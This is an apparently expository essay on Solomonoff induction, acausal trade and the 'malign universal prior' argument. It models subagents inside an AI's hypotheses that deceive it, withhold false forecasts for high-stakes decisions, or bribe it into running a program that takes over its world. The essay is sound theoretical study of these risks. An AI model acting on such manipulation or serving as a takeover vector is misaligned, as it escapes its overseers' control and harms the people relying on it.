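# Acausal trade between an agent and a subagent inside its universal-prior world model

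## Universal prediction, acausal trade and the independence assumption

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. An agent using it treats every computer program as a possible explanation of its data. The agent gives short programs more credence than long ones and discards any program whose output doesn't match its observations. No physical computer could carry out the procedure in full, because it involves infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Theorists still use it as a standard of ideal learning.

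Some of those programs simulate worlds, which can contain reasoners with their own aims. One of these reasoners might work out that an agent elsewhere predicts by this method, and might try to trade with it. It could predict that the agent will output a certain string and arrange for a reward to follow. Each acts on its own prediction of what the other does, without negotiating, and decision theorists call this acausal trade. The usual theory of prediction does not account for it, because that theory assumes an agent's predictions are independent of what the agent is about to do.

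### The universal prior

Start with a universal computer, a machine U that can run any program. It reads the program as a string of bits and prints its output one bit at a time, without ever going back to erase. The universal prior gives a finite string x the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (If a program already prints x, longer programs that merely add bits to its end do not count again.) Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, offers a rough picture of the formula: M(x) is the chance that the machine prints x when coin flips supply its program. A particular ten-bit program comes up once in 1,024 attempts, a particular twenty-bit program about once in a million. To forecast the bit that follows x, the agent takes a ratio. The probability of a 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

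Each program in the sum is a hypothesis, and its share of the total is its weight. Program length stands in for complexity, following Andrey Kolmogorov, who defined the complexity K(x) of a string x as the length of the shortest program that prints it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares a thousand nines, which a one-line loop can print, with a thousand random digits, which a program can print only by listing them in full.

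A toy example with four programs shows how the weights change. The programs start with weights of 1/8, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, which are rescaled in the table to add up to one. The agent then observes a 0, followed by a 1.

| Output of the program | Length | Weight at the start | Weight after 0 | Weight after 01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000000… | 3 bits | 4/11 | 4/7 | 0 |
| 111111… | 3 bits | 4/11 | 0 | 0 |
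| 010101… | 4 bits | 2/11 | 2/7 | 2/3 |
| 011111… | 5 bits | 1/11 | 1/7 | 1/3 |

After the first 0, the agent expects a 1 with probability 3/7. After 01, it expects a 0 with probability 2/3, because the alternating program has 2/3 of the remaining weight. That program has twice the weight of the other remaining program, as it did before any data arrived. Data can eliminate hypotheses, but they don't change the ratio between two hypotheses that predicted them equally well. A strange hypothesis that matches every observation therefore keeps the weight its length gave it, relative to the others that match.

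The choice of machine affects program lengths, so a world that is simple on one machine can be complicated on another. Neth points out that on a "gruesome" machine, the shortest program whose output starts with ten zeros might continue with ones, and an agent using this machine would expect ones. The standard defence is that any universal machine can imitate any other given an interpreter of fixed length, so disagreements between priors fade as data accumulate. Neth accepts this for the ideal prior but argues that computable approximations to it do not always converge in the same way.

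A program's running time does not affect its weight. A program that prints its first bit after a trillion years of computation has the same weight as one of equal length that prints it immediately.

### What the theory guarantees

The case for the universal prior rests on a bound on its errors. Suppose that some program of L bits generates the data, and count a mistake whenever the agent puts at least half of its probability on the wrong next bit. Each mistake removes at least half of the surviving hypotheses' total weight, before any rescaling. The true program keeps its original weight of 2^(−L), so the total can never fall below that. Since the total starts at no more than 1, it can halve at most L times. An agent facing a source with a 1,000-bit program therefore makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence runs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter,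 2015) states the bound in this form, with K(x) for L. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives a slightly looser bound of about 1.4 mistakes per bit of program.

Solomonoff's theorem also covers sources that involve chance. Let μ be the computable probability distribution that produces the data, and let the error at each step be the squared difference between the agent's probability for the next bit and the true one. According to the summary in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), the expected total error over the infinite future is less than roughly K(μ) ln 2, where K(μ) is the description length of μ. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, regards this as the key result that justifies using Solomonoff's method on long sequences of low complexity.

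The theorem assumes that the source is computable and does not depend on what the agent does. The second assumption can fail when the agent's own outputs are part of the data. The theorem also limits how many errors occur, but not when they occur. If the bound allows a thousand errors, they could be scattered over trivial bits or all fall on bits where the agent has something important at stake.

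### The pointer

Suppose an agent predicts the readings of a laboratory thermometer, and one of its hypotheses is a program that simulates the physics of the whole universe from its first moment. The simulation produces every event in cosmic history, and the thermometer accounts for almost none of it. The program therefore also needs a pointer, which some writers call a bridge rule, to specify where in the simulated world to find the data and how to turn physical states into bits.

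A pointer needs bits to distinguish its target from all the other places it could point to. Singling out one location among a trillion equally nondescript ones takes about 40 bits, and each bit halves the weight of the hypothesis. A location with a short description needs fewer bits. In a world that begins from a small pattern, "the cell at the centre, from the first step" takes far fewer bits to specify than "this wire in this building on the third planet".

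A program can use a shorter pointer if other parts of it are longer. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates this with programs that predict what a certain person will type next. One program could simulate only the person and the room. Its pointer would be simple, but it would have to specify the starting state of a human body atom by atom. Another could simulate the entire universe, whose laws and initial conditions may be short to describe, but it would need a long pointer to the keyboard. Xu thinks the second program could be shorter, although he expects the step "pick out the typing" to be very complicated. He also considers a program that simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours and pass on what the person types. If the laws of that universe are simple enough, this program could be the shortest of the three.

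The shortest program may not split neatly into laws and a pointer. It might combine the two in some way that nobody has thought of. Most arguments in the area assume the split so that the two lengths can be estimated separately.

### Subagents nobody wrote

Xu's last candidate is a program that contains only laws, a starting state and a pointer. Everything else, including its inhabitants, arises from running it. The usual illustration is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a rule about their neighbours, because the rule is tiny and can support any computation. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that would lead to intelligent life and 2 for a pointer that samples one cell at long intervals, and estimates a total of about 16 bytes, with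 a plausible range of 10 to 1,000.

The 8 bytes is the weak figure in that sum. No one has exhibited a small pattern from which intelligence evolves, and Xu says he is no expert on the matter. The reasoning behind his guess is easier to defend. Evolution needs only things that copy themselves with variation, and the universal prior does not penalize programs for the aeons this takes. If even a few short programs lead to evolved life, the mixture contains reasoners with goals. Such a reasoner inside a hypothesis's computation is a subagent, and the agent that uses the mixture to predict and choose is the outer agent.

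A subagent can affect predictions if it gains control of the location that the pointer picks out. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100 on, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. By moving the iron, people would influence the forecasts of anyone who gives weight to that program. The program is too contrived to have much weight, but a civilisation could search for pointers with shorter descriptions and take control of the locations they pick out. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that some civilisations would do this, and Xu builds on his argument.

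A subagent is malign if it uses its predictions to pursue goals that differ from the outer agent's, even if it bears no ill will. For example, a civilisation that biases its forecasts because it wants more of its own art in the cosmos is malign in this sense.

Xu argues that a malign hypothesis needs no extra instruction saying when to stop predicting correctly, because the subagents inside the program work out for themselves that they should predict well until an important moment comes. Their plans, like everything else they work out, add nothing to the length of the laws that gave rise to them. Xu is replying to the objection that a program that predicts correctly for a million steps and then deviates should be longer than an honest version that never deviates. The reply seems right that malign intent adds no length once a program contains capable subagents, but it leaves open whether such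 a program is shorter than an honest description of the data.

### Acausal trade

Two people live in regions of the universe so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. One is a forester who wants as many forests as possible, anywhere in the universe. The other is a librarian who wants the same for libraries. The forester's land is dry and stony, and he can create either one forest or ten libraries with his resources. The librarian's land is wet, and she can create either one library or ten forests.

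| | The librarian builds ten forests | The librarian builds one library |
|---|---|---|
| The forester builds ten libraries | 10 forests, 10 libraries | 0 forests, 11 libraries |
| The forester builds one forest | 11 forests, 0 libraries | 1 forest, 1 library |

If each builds only what they want themselves, the universe gains one forest and one library. If each builds what the other wants, it gains ten of each. They cannot communicate, but suppose each knows enough about how people like the other reason to predict the other's decision. The librarian decides to build forests if she predicts that the forester will build libraries, and to build libraries otherwise. The forester predicts that she will follow this rule, which gives him a reason to build libraries, and both end up better off.

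The situation resembles Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if she predicts that the player will take that box alone and leave behind a visible thousand dollars. The librarian's ten forests correspond to the million, and the one forest at home corresponds to the thousand. The librarian's case is a trade because the librarian, unlike Newcomb's predictor, has a stake in the outcome.

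The exchange works only if each side can predict the other better than chance. *Acausal Trade*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, lists ways this could happen: a party might know the other's source code, simulate the other, or know that the two of them think alike. It might also know only that the other is a powerful optimiser with certain goals, and calculate what such an optimiser would do. A party need not be sure that its partner exists, since it can weigh its effort by the probability. Each side must also gain by its own values, so it must care about something the other can provide. Finally, each must act only because the other does. The forester has no reason to do anything for the librarian if she would plant forests whatever he did, or if she would never plant them.

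One objection is that the forester should cheat by switching to planting his own forest at the last moment. *Acausal Trade* replies that a capable partner would predict the switch too, so a forester disposed to cheat would get no forests in return. The strength of this reply depends on how accurate the predictions are, which neither party could check in a real case.

Trade differs from deception, in which one party gains because the other misunderstands the situation. A subagent deceives the outer agent if it imitates an honest simulation for years and then gives a false forecast so that the outer agent builds the wrong machine. The outer agent would have refused to build the machine had it understood the situation.

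Threats are harder to separate from trade, because a victim who gives in may fully understand the situation. Suppose that ten wild forests already stand in the librarian's region, and she will burn them unless she predicts that the forester builds libraries. If he complies, there will be ten forests, and if he refuses, there will be only the one he plants. He does better by complying, but without the librarian there would have been eleven. In a trade, both parties do better than if they had never taken account of each other, and here the forester does worse. Applying this test requires judging what the other party would otherwise have done, which can be hard when the outer agent knows the subagent's whole world only as a hypothesis.

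### Intervention and conditioning

Whether the forester should build libraries depends on how he evaluates the act. He gives a weight of one half to each of two hypotheses, that the librarian builds forests and that she builds her library. He also believes her predictions of him are right nine times out of ten.

He can evaluate by intervention, holding the weights fixed while he compares his options. Her decision then contributes 5 forests on average whatever he does. Planting a forest himself brings the expected total to 6, and choosing libraries leaves it at 5, so he plants the forest. He would make the same choice for any fixed weights, since his own forest always adds exactly one.

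He can instead evaluate by conditioning. He supposes that he has just learned of his own act, updates the weights, and then works out the result. If he learns that he builds libraries, it is 90 per cent likely that she predicted this and built forests worth 10 to him, so his expected total is 9. If he learns that he plants his own forest, he gets 1 from it and has a 10 per cent chance of her 10, so his expected total is 2. He therefore builds the libraries. With these payoffs, conditioning favours the trade whenever her predictions are right more than 55 per cent of the time.

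Philosophers call the intervention rule causal decision theory and the conditioning rule evidential decision theory, and they have not settled which is correct. A defender of intervention says that the forester cannot affect the librarian's choice, so he gains nothing by giving up a forest to make her generosity more probable. A defender of conditioning answers that a forester who reasons this way expects six forests and, nine times out of ten, finds one. The dispute matters for acausal trade because an agent that evaluates each act by intervention has no reason to keep its side of the bargain, however reliable its partner.

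### The independence assumption

The universal prior was designed for a passive observer. Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that acts, in a theoretical model called AIXI, and had to choose how to treat the agent's own actions. At each step, AIXI takes an action a and the environment returns a percept e (an observation and a reward). Leike and Hutter describe each hypothesis ν as a function that takes the actions as input and returns probabilities for the percepts, written ν(e ‖ a). They stress that this is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. Each hypothesis predicts what the agent will see given its actions, but not which actions it will take.

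AIXI therefore evaluates actions as interventions. A hypothesis gains weight when it assigned high probability to the observed percepts, given the actions that preceded them. The action under consideration does not affect the weights. Leike and Hutter note that the agent learns to predict correctly the value of the actions it takes but not, in general, the value of actions it never tries.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, liken AIXI's position to that of a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is computing him. They then examine a variant, joint AIXI, that drops this separation. Its hypotheses assign probabilities to the whole history, actions included, and the weight of hypothesis i at the moment of choice is proportional to

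w_i × ν_i(history so far, followed by the action under consideration).

When joint AIXI considers an action, it shifts weight toward the hypotheses that assigned that action a higher probability. Take two hypotheses of equal weight. Under the first, the forester builds libraries with probability 0.9 and the librarian builds forests. Under the second, the forester builds libraries with probability 0.1 and the librarian builds her library. While considering building libraries, AIXI would leave both weights at 0.5, whereas joint AIXI would change them to 0.9 and 0.1. Wyeth and Hutter therefore describe joint AIXI as a kind of evidential decision theory.

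Their analysis also shows when the distinction between conditioning and intervention makes no difference. Suppose that a hypothesis consists of a policy π for the agent and an environment ν, and that the prior treats the two as independent, giving the hypothesis the weight 2^(−K(π)) × 2^(−K(ν)). Learning the agent's action then changes the weights of the policies but not those of the environments, so conditioning and intervention give the same answer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) starts from the possibility that policy and environment may depend on each other, and therefore recommends a joint prior over them. They are dependent, for example, when the environment contains a subagent that models the outer agent.

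The independence assumption is that the mixture's predictions do not depend on which agent uses it or on what that agent will choose. Part of this assumption is that the hypotheses take actions as inputs and do not predict them. This part holds for AIXI by construction, but a theorist can remove it, as in joint AIXI.

The other part of the independence assumption is that no hypothesis chooses its predictions based on who will use them. No definition or theorem imposes this. The class of hypotheses includes every program of the right form, including programs in which a subagent simulates possible outer agents, guesses which of them are using its predictions, and adjusts its output accordingly. The error bound for a passive observer holds regardless of what happens inside the programs, but a subagent that knows who is relying on its predictions can save the permitted errors for the bits where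 they would benefit it most. People tend to picture the hypotheses as inert descriptions, like rival weather models, so they naturally expect the errors to occur regardless of their consequences.

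## A subagent that predicts the string the agent will output

An outer agent has to output one string of n bits. It gives credence to two hypotheses about its world, T and M. Under T, the world is ordinary and nobody in it cares about the string. Under M, the computation that produces the agent's data contains a subagent, which has predicted that the agent will output a particular string s and has arranged a reward of R if it does. If T is true, outputting s leaves the agent slightly worse off, by c, than another string would have. How large does R have to be before the agent outputs s?

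| | Under T | Under M |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 1 − w | w |
| Probability that the agent outputs s | 2^(−n) | 1 |
| Value to the agent of outputting s | −c | R |
| Value to the agent of any other string | 0 | 0 |

The model is an illustration with arbitrary numbers. The "promise" in it is M's forecast that a reward follows s and that nothing follows any other string. The outer agent never receives a message. Instead, an ideal agent runs M's program with each possible output and sees what follows.

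The subagent may want s for its own sake. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu gives the example of an outer agent deciding which program to write and run next. Subagents would like that program to serve their values, and the most ambitious might try to get the outer agent to write a program that brings them into existence in its world. The subagent may also want to use the outer agent's output to influence what that agent believes later.

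### The price of the string

Suppose that the agent evaluates by intervention, with the weights fixed. Outputting s is then worth wR − (1 − w)c, and any other string is worth 0. The agent outputs s if

w > c / (R + c).

With c = 0.01 and R = 1, the weight of M has to exceed about 1 in 101, so M's program can be at most six bits longer than T's. The agent should take a hypothesis that close to the leading one seriously even without the offer. If M's weight is instead 2^(−30), about one in a billion, the reward has to exceed about 10.7 million, or about a billion times c. If the agent's scale of value has a maximum of 1, as it does in many formal treatments, the subagent cannot offer that much.

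An agent that evaluates by conditioning first updates on the news that it outputs s. M gave this news probability 1 and T gave it probability 2^(−n), so the odds of M against T become

w / ((1 − w) × 2^(−n)), or roughly w × 2^n.

With n = 40 and w = 2^(−30), the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of M. The agent is now almost certain of the reward, and any R above c/1,024 is enough. If c = 0.01, that is a reward of about 0.00001. Moving from intervention to conditioning has reduced the reward needed by a factor of 2^40, about a trillion.

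Each bit of output that agrees with s doubles M's odds, so longer strings are cheaper to buy.

| Length of the string | Odds of M to T after s | Smallest sufficient R, for c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 to 1,048,576 | about 10,500 |
| 20 bits | 1 to 1,024 | about 10 |
| 30 bits | 1 to 1 | 0.01 |
| 40 bits | 1,024 to 1 | about 0.00001 |

The trillion-fold discount depends entirely on treating the output as evidence about which hypothesis is true. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) give the evidential theorist's argument that an act more likely under one hidden state of the world than under another is evidence about which state holds, whatever the causal connections. Here the hidden state is whichever of T and M is true.

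The same paper shows that "conditioning" is ambiguous for an agent that acts more than once, because the agent could condition on its next action alone or on its entire future policy. Suppose that the outer agent outputs the forty bits of s one at a time, that under T the loss comes right after the first bit, and that under M the reward comes after the last. An agent that conditions on its next action finds that the first bit only raises M's odds to 2^(−29). It expects to incur the loss and so learn that M is false, and it would start only for a reward of about 5.4 million or more. An agent that conditions on its whole policy has odds of 1,024 to 1 in M's favour from the beginning, so it starts. An early percept that can tell M from T therefore protects only the agent that conditions on its next action.

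Both parts of the independence assumption fail in this model. The weights change with the act the agent is considering, and the subagent chose its prediction with this agent in mind.

### Whether the agent's own output is evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) argues that an agent should not update on its own outputs in this way. Its example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A statistical model has learned from the records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the box containing it. An agent that does not know where the prize is picks a box by sampling from this model. If the agent conditions on its own choice, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked. If it treats the choice as an intervention, it correctly assigns probability 1/2 to the prize being there.

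They call the false certainty a delusion and write out the two updates side by side. If a hidden state h starts with the weight P(h), its weight after an act a and an observation o is proportional to

P(h) × P(a | h) × P(o | h, a) by conditioning, and to

P(h) × P(o | h, a) by intervention.

The factor P(a | h) makes all the difference. It is 1 under M and 2^(−40) under T.

Counting agents suggests that Ortega and colleagues are right about the string. Suppose 2^30 agents face the choice, one in a world where M is true and the rest in worlds where T is true. They all condition on their outputs, so they all output s. One receives R and about a billion lose 0.01 each, so the group comes out ahead only if R exceeds 10.7 million. That is also the threshold for an agent that treats its output as an intervention. Yet each agent had put the odds at 1,024 to 1 in favor of being rewarded. T treated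 their outputs as coin flips, but they output s every time, and M gained weight from T's mistake.

The forester in the earlier example had a better reason to condition than the outer agent does. He knew that the librarian existed and that she predicted him correctly nine times in ten, so a population of conditioning foresters would end up with more forests. The outer agent doesn't know whether a subagent exists, and its own output is poor evidence about this because it would output s in the T worlds too.

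Everitt and colleagues give an example with this structure. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent is offered a kitten. Petting it is evidence of infection, so the evidential rule advises against it, even though leaving the kitten alone doesn't cure an infection. If M is a program that merely happens to print s, the agent's choice of string is like its choice about the kitten. A subagent is more like the predictor in Newcomb's problem if it studied the agent's decision rule and would have named another string had the rule been different. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends on the causal story: if the choice of box came first and the prize followed it, choosing a box would determine where the prize is. A subagent that puts the prize wherever it expects the agent to look is somewhere between that case and one where the prize is placed independently of the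 choice.

A defender of conditioning can accept the head count but argue that the problem is T, and that the agent needs a better one. If the agent really believed that its outputs would be random in an ordinary world, then outputting exactly the string that M predicted was surprising evidence, and the agent should have taken it seriously.

### A better T

If T gives s probability q instead of 2^(−n), the odds of M after the output are w/((1 − w)q), or roughly w/q. M is then more likely than T whenever q is below w, however well T predicted the agent before that output.

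Some ways of improving T can make the agent more willing to accept. Suppose that T includes a good model of the agent, and so assigns a very low probability q to the agent outputting something as pointless as s. The lower q is, the more strongly outputting s favours M. If q is 2^(−50), outputting s raises M's odds to about a million to one. The agent accepts whenever wR exceeds qc, which can happen even if M remains less likely than T. With R = 1 and c = 0.01, it accepts whenever q is below a hundred times w, or about one in 10.7 million.

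If T predicts that the agent will output s, then q is close to 1, the output is unsurprising, M stays at one in a billion, and the agent refuses. So a deterministic agent of this kind cannot have an accurate T, because it does the opposite of what T predicts. The prediction can match the agent's behavior only when q is about one in 10.7 million, where the agent is indifferent and could output s with that frequency. Formal theories of agents that predict their own actions have to deal with this kind of circularity.

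If q is exactly zero, outputting s rules out every hypothesis except M. Everitt and colleagues exclude this case by requiring every hidden state to give every action a nonzero probability, because an agent cannot condition on an action that has probability zero under its model. Their requirement sets no minimum, so q can still be small enough to cause the problem.

### Choosing the string

So far w has been a given, but in the universal prior it depends on the length of M's program, which must either contain s or compute it. Suppose the program would have a weight of 2^(−30) without the string. If s is forty arbitrary bits that a programmer has to write into the program, the weight falls to 2^(−70). Outputting s then multiplies M's odds by 2^40, which brings them back to 2^(−30). Including the string therefore gains the subagent nothing, and the agent again wants its 10.7 million.

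The subagent has to infer s. Xu points out that subagents can work out malign plans without making the program any longer, and the same applies to strings. If the laws of the subagent's world and its own reasoning lead it to s, then s adds no bits to the program's length. But it is hard to say what could lead it to s.

The subagent could simulate the outer agent, but the outer agent evaluates its mixture by running every program, including M, so a faithful simulation would contain the subagent running its own simulation. No program can compute the ideal mixture exactly anyway. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, lists a version of this problem among the obstacles to malign hypotheses: civilisations in computable worlds have no access to the universal prior itself, which may make it hard for them to reason about one another. Commenters on *Am I confused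 about the malign universal prior argument* dispute a similar point. One says that the argument needs a gap between the power required to use the prior and the power required to understand it well enough to control it. Another answers that such gaps are common, because most problems have both fast and slow solutions, but concedes that a malign hypothesis must run a more efficient algorithm than the one using it.

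A full simulation may be unnecessary. A subagent that knows only that the outer agent conditions, and that T treats its outputs as random, can infer that the agent will output whatever string M predicts, provided the reward exceeds a very low threshold. But the prediction would be equally self-fulfilling for all 2^40 strings, so this doesn't help the subagent choose one.

When people have to coordinate without talking, they look for an option that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. The obvious focal point here, a string of forty zeros, is very likely too simple to work. A string that stands out has a short description, and the mixture contains ordinary hypotheses that use it, such as an ordinary world whose agent happens to output forty zeros. If describing the string takes k bits, those hypotheses together give it a probability q of at least roughly 2^(−k). With R = 1 and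 c = 0.01, the agent accepts only if q is below one in 10.7 million, so k has to be at least 24, and forty zeros very likely take fewer bits than that to describe.

The subagent therefore needs a string that it can infer but that is hard to describe in ordinary terms. The text of a program it wants the outer agent to run is a reasonable candidate, since the subagent's goals would largely determine the text. Even then, a copycat hypothesis can compete with M by running M's program to compute s, then describing an ordinary world in which the agent outputs s and receives nothing. If M consists of T plus thirty bits, the copycat needs those thirty bits and a few more to join the parts. If joining them takes five bits, M's odds against all its rivals fall from 1,024 to 1 to about 31 to 1. The agent would still accept, but with less reason for confidence.

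Other subagents can also make the plan fail. If there is one for each of the 2^40 strings, and they share a total weight of w evenly, then whatever the agent outputs, one subagent is right and the others are ruled out. The survivor's odds against T equal the group's odds at the start, so the group has gained nothing. Every string also carries the same promise, so the agent has no reason to prefer s. The effect returns if the subagents concentrate on fewer strings. With c = 0.01 and R = 1, a group spread evenly over as many as 100,000 strings still gets the agent to output one of them.

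Xu discusses the general form of this objection, that civilisations with different aims would cancel out each other's influence. He replies that the civilisation with the shortest program may outweigh all the others, and that few civilisations will be both simple enough to matter and interested in a given decision. If a hundred equal ones did compete, he suggests, each could act with a probability of 1 per cent, or they could trade among themselves and agree on one direction in which to push. The trading suggestion assumes that they can solve a coordination problem much like the one in the model, but with more parties.

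### Payment in weight

The entry *Acausal Trade* notes that trade between very unequal parties works only if the weaker one can still do something worthwhile for the stronger. An outer agent that conditions always has weight to offer. Conditioning on the output raises M's share of the agent's credence from a billionth to 99.9 per cent, so for the time being the agent's forecasts are essentially the subagent's.

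The subagent gains weight from the deal only if the agent counts its past outputs as evidence. An agent that follows the intervention formula of Ortega and colleagues drops the factor P(a | h) for past acts as well, so M would stay at 2^(−30) even if the agent output s.

A subagent with weight can give up some of it to make false forecasts. Suppose that it wants the outer agent to expect an event that T correctly rules out, and that M gives the event a probability of 7/8. When the event fails to happen, M's odds relative to T fall by a factor of eight, because M gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/8 and T gave it 1. If the odds start at 1,024 to 1, the subagent can do this three times, lowering them to 128, then 16, then 2. On those three occasions the outer agent expects the false event with probabilities of about 87, 87 and 82 per cent. If M had forecast the event with certainty,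 the first failure would have eliminated M. M's odds double another forty times when it correctly predicts the next forty-bit output, provided T still treats outputs as random.

A commenter on Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* observes that a malicious hypothesis is penalized each time it visibly departs from the correct one. The commenter expects attackers to delay their first departure until late, so a long period of passive observation is no defence. A commenter on Xu's post goes further and argues that with enough data the subagents can have no influence at all, because they lose weight with every false forecast and the error bound eventually rules them out. The same commenter makes an exception for self-fulfilling prophecies, since the bound can fail when the world responds to the predictor's outputs.

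A subagent can make some false forecasts without any loss of weight. A commenter on Wyeth's post mentions forecasts about options that the agent is unlikely to choose. If M predicts a disaster after option B, the agent avoids B and never finds out whether the forecast was wrong, so the subagent has steered the decision and kept its weight. Another reader of Xu's post makes the more general point that malign subagents can save their false forecasts for important decisions on which the agent gets no feedback. This seems to me the most worrying use of the weight, because the subagent can repeat it without using the weight up.

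### When the reward does not come

If T is true, the agent outputs s to its own detriment and the promised reward doesn't arrive. M had predicted the reward with certainty, so its weight falls to zero. A subagent that promises an immediate reward therefore keeps its 99.9 per cent weight only from the output until the reward was due, which is too short a time to use it.

The subagent would do better to promise the reward for a later date. Until then, M and T predict the same observations, so M keeps its odds of 1,024 to 1. Delay makes the reward less attractive to an agent that discounts the future, but the agent gives up so little in exchange that this hardly matters. An agent that discounts by 1 per cent per step would still accept a reward of 1 due 1,147 steps later, and the subagent can use its weight throughout that time.

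Wyeth, replying to a commenter, says that the agent starts to learn as soon as the two hypotheses make different predictions, for example when a promise goes unfulfilled. The commenter answers that this may be too late if the agent had to do something irreversible in return for the promise, such as building a copy of the other party or handing over all power. The subagent's offer in the string model was small because c was assumed to be 0.01. If s is the text of a program that takes over the agent's world, c is enormous, and at odds of 1,024 to 1 the subagent has to offer about a thousandth of c. It can do this only if the agent's values allow rewards that large.

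In a comment on *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, Paul Christiano considers a system that is almost certain it lives in a simulation and acts wrongly because of that belief. He hopes that after its hundredth failed prediction, the system would learn the general lesson. In the string model, this does not happen automatically, because eliminating M does not rule out a second hypothesis with another subagent, another string and a later date. The agent learns to distrust the whole family only if the mixture contains a hypothesis that treats such promises as a class and has predicted their failure.

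Wyeth suggests that a threat may stay credible longer than a promise, because an agent that complies never sees whether the other party would have carried it out. This fits an agent that evaluates by intervention. Let M predict a loss of D after every string except s, with no reward for s. The agent complies if wD exceeds (1 − w)c, so D must be above 10.7 million, the same threshold as for a reward. After complying, it sees nothing that counts against M.

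An agent that conditions is almost immune to the same threat. M predicts with certainty that the agent will give in, so when the agent conditions on outputting any other string, it rules out M and the threat with it. If M instead leaves a small probability ε that the agent defies it, conditioning on defiance lowers M's odds to about ε times w. So in this model, a subagent can bribe the agent with a hundred-thousandth of a unit but can hardly influence it with threats. This result depends on M predicting that the threat will work, and a subagent has little reason to make a threat that it expects to fail.

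### Trade or deception

If M is true, the exchange is a trade by the test given earlier. The agent gains R, the subagent gains a string it wanted, and each does better than if it had ignored the other.

Suppose instead that T is true and that no subagent like M's exists anywhere. The agent loses c, but no one receives it. If the agent had sensible odds, it made a reasonable bet and lost. If it reached 1,024 to 1 because T contained no information about the agent's habits, it misled itself, and Ortega and colleagues' term "delusion" applies.

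In the harder case, T is true of the outer agent's world and the subagent exists in some other world. The subagent has made its world print a forecast of reward, knowing that the reward will not arrive wherever the forecast is false. It gets the string it wanted and gives nothing in return. The agent would have refused if it had understood this, so this is deception. To make it a trade, the subagent would have to give the outer agent something in the subagent's own world that the agent values wherever it happens, as the librarian does with forests. It might also run a copy of the agent and reward the copy. Neither would ever show up in the outer agent's data, so the agent could not check whether the subagent had done it, and seeing no sign of it would not be evidence that the subagent hadn't.

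How easily the subagent can cheat depends on how well the outer agent models it. An ideal agent runs M's program and finds out whether the reward follows in M's world. An agent with limited computing power has to reason about M from outside, and Arbital notes that a distant superintelligence would prefer such an agent to expect the reward without the superintelligence having to use any resources. A commenter replies that if the agent is good enough to detect a pretence, the superintelligence will deliver the reward, since doing so takes few resources compared with what it gains.

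Readers of Wyeth's post disagree about whether to call this a trade. One proposes that the universal prior is malign because it leads agents into bad acausal trades. On this view, the subagent's offer would be fair if the prior's weights were right, but if they favour the subagent's world by a few bits too many, the agent accepts too little in return. Wyeth objects that believing you may be in someone's simulation is different from trading with them, and that a causal decision theorist serves only the world it thinks it is in. Both descriptions give the same condition for outputting s, wR > (1 − w)c. If the prior overrates M by ten bits, the subagent can get the agent to output s by offering about a thousandth of the reward that the correct weight would require.

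In the comments on Xu's post, one commenter said that ruling out malign hypotheses would take a decision-theoretic approach. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, asked what that meant. She remarked that the attack has a "structure similar to acausal bargaining" between the AI and the attacker, so decision theories that block such bargaining could plausibly block the attack too. The commenter explained that he meant an agent that has values about the world itself, chooses by expected utility given its action, and uses Solomonoff induction only to learn how its decisions correlate with what it values.

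Kosoy suggested this without giving a proof. The string model supports much of it, since each party acts on a prediction of the other and some terms benefit both. But the subagent sets both the string and the reward, and a conditioning agent accepts almost any offer, so the subagent gets nearly all of the gain unless a competitor promises more for a different string. An agent designed to refuse such exchanges would change those terms.

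A commenter on Wyeth's post doubts that any decision theory can help, because an agent needs beliefs before it can choose, and to the agent a malign hypothesis is just another belief about the world. The calculations support this doubt only when M has a large weight. At a weight of one in a billion, switching from conditioning to intervention raises the minimum reward that would get the agent to output s from 0.00001 to 10.7 million. At a weight of one in fifty, an agent that is offered R = 1 and loses 0.01 by outputting s will output it under either rule.

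## A civilisation that writes the data another world is predicting

In a 2016 argument, Paul Christiano supposes that in 2020 some people build a camera for an AI system, condition the universal prior on the string of bits it outputs, and base economically important decisions on the forecasts. He argues that by this time most of the weight probably belongs to programs in which a civilisation in some other world is deliberately producing the camera's data. Unlike the subagent in the string model, this civilisation doesn't have to offer the outer agent anything, and the outer agent need never think about subagents.

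The people with the camera are the outer agent, and the members of the civilisation are the subagents. Both predict the camera's next bits, and the civilisation also predicts what the people will do with the forecast.

### A simple world and a place to write

Christiano starts, as Xu does, from a short program whose world evolves life. He thinks this life would probably spread until intelligent beings controlled most of the world. He guesses that Turing machines with only two to four internal states could run a physics rich enough for this, but gives no example. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules.

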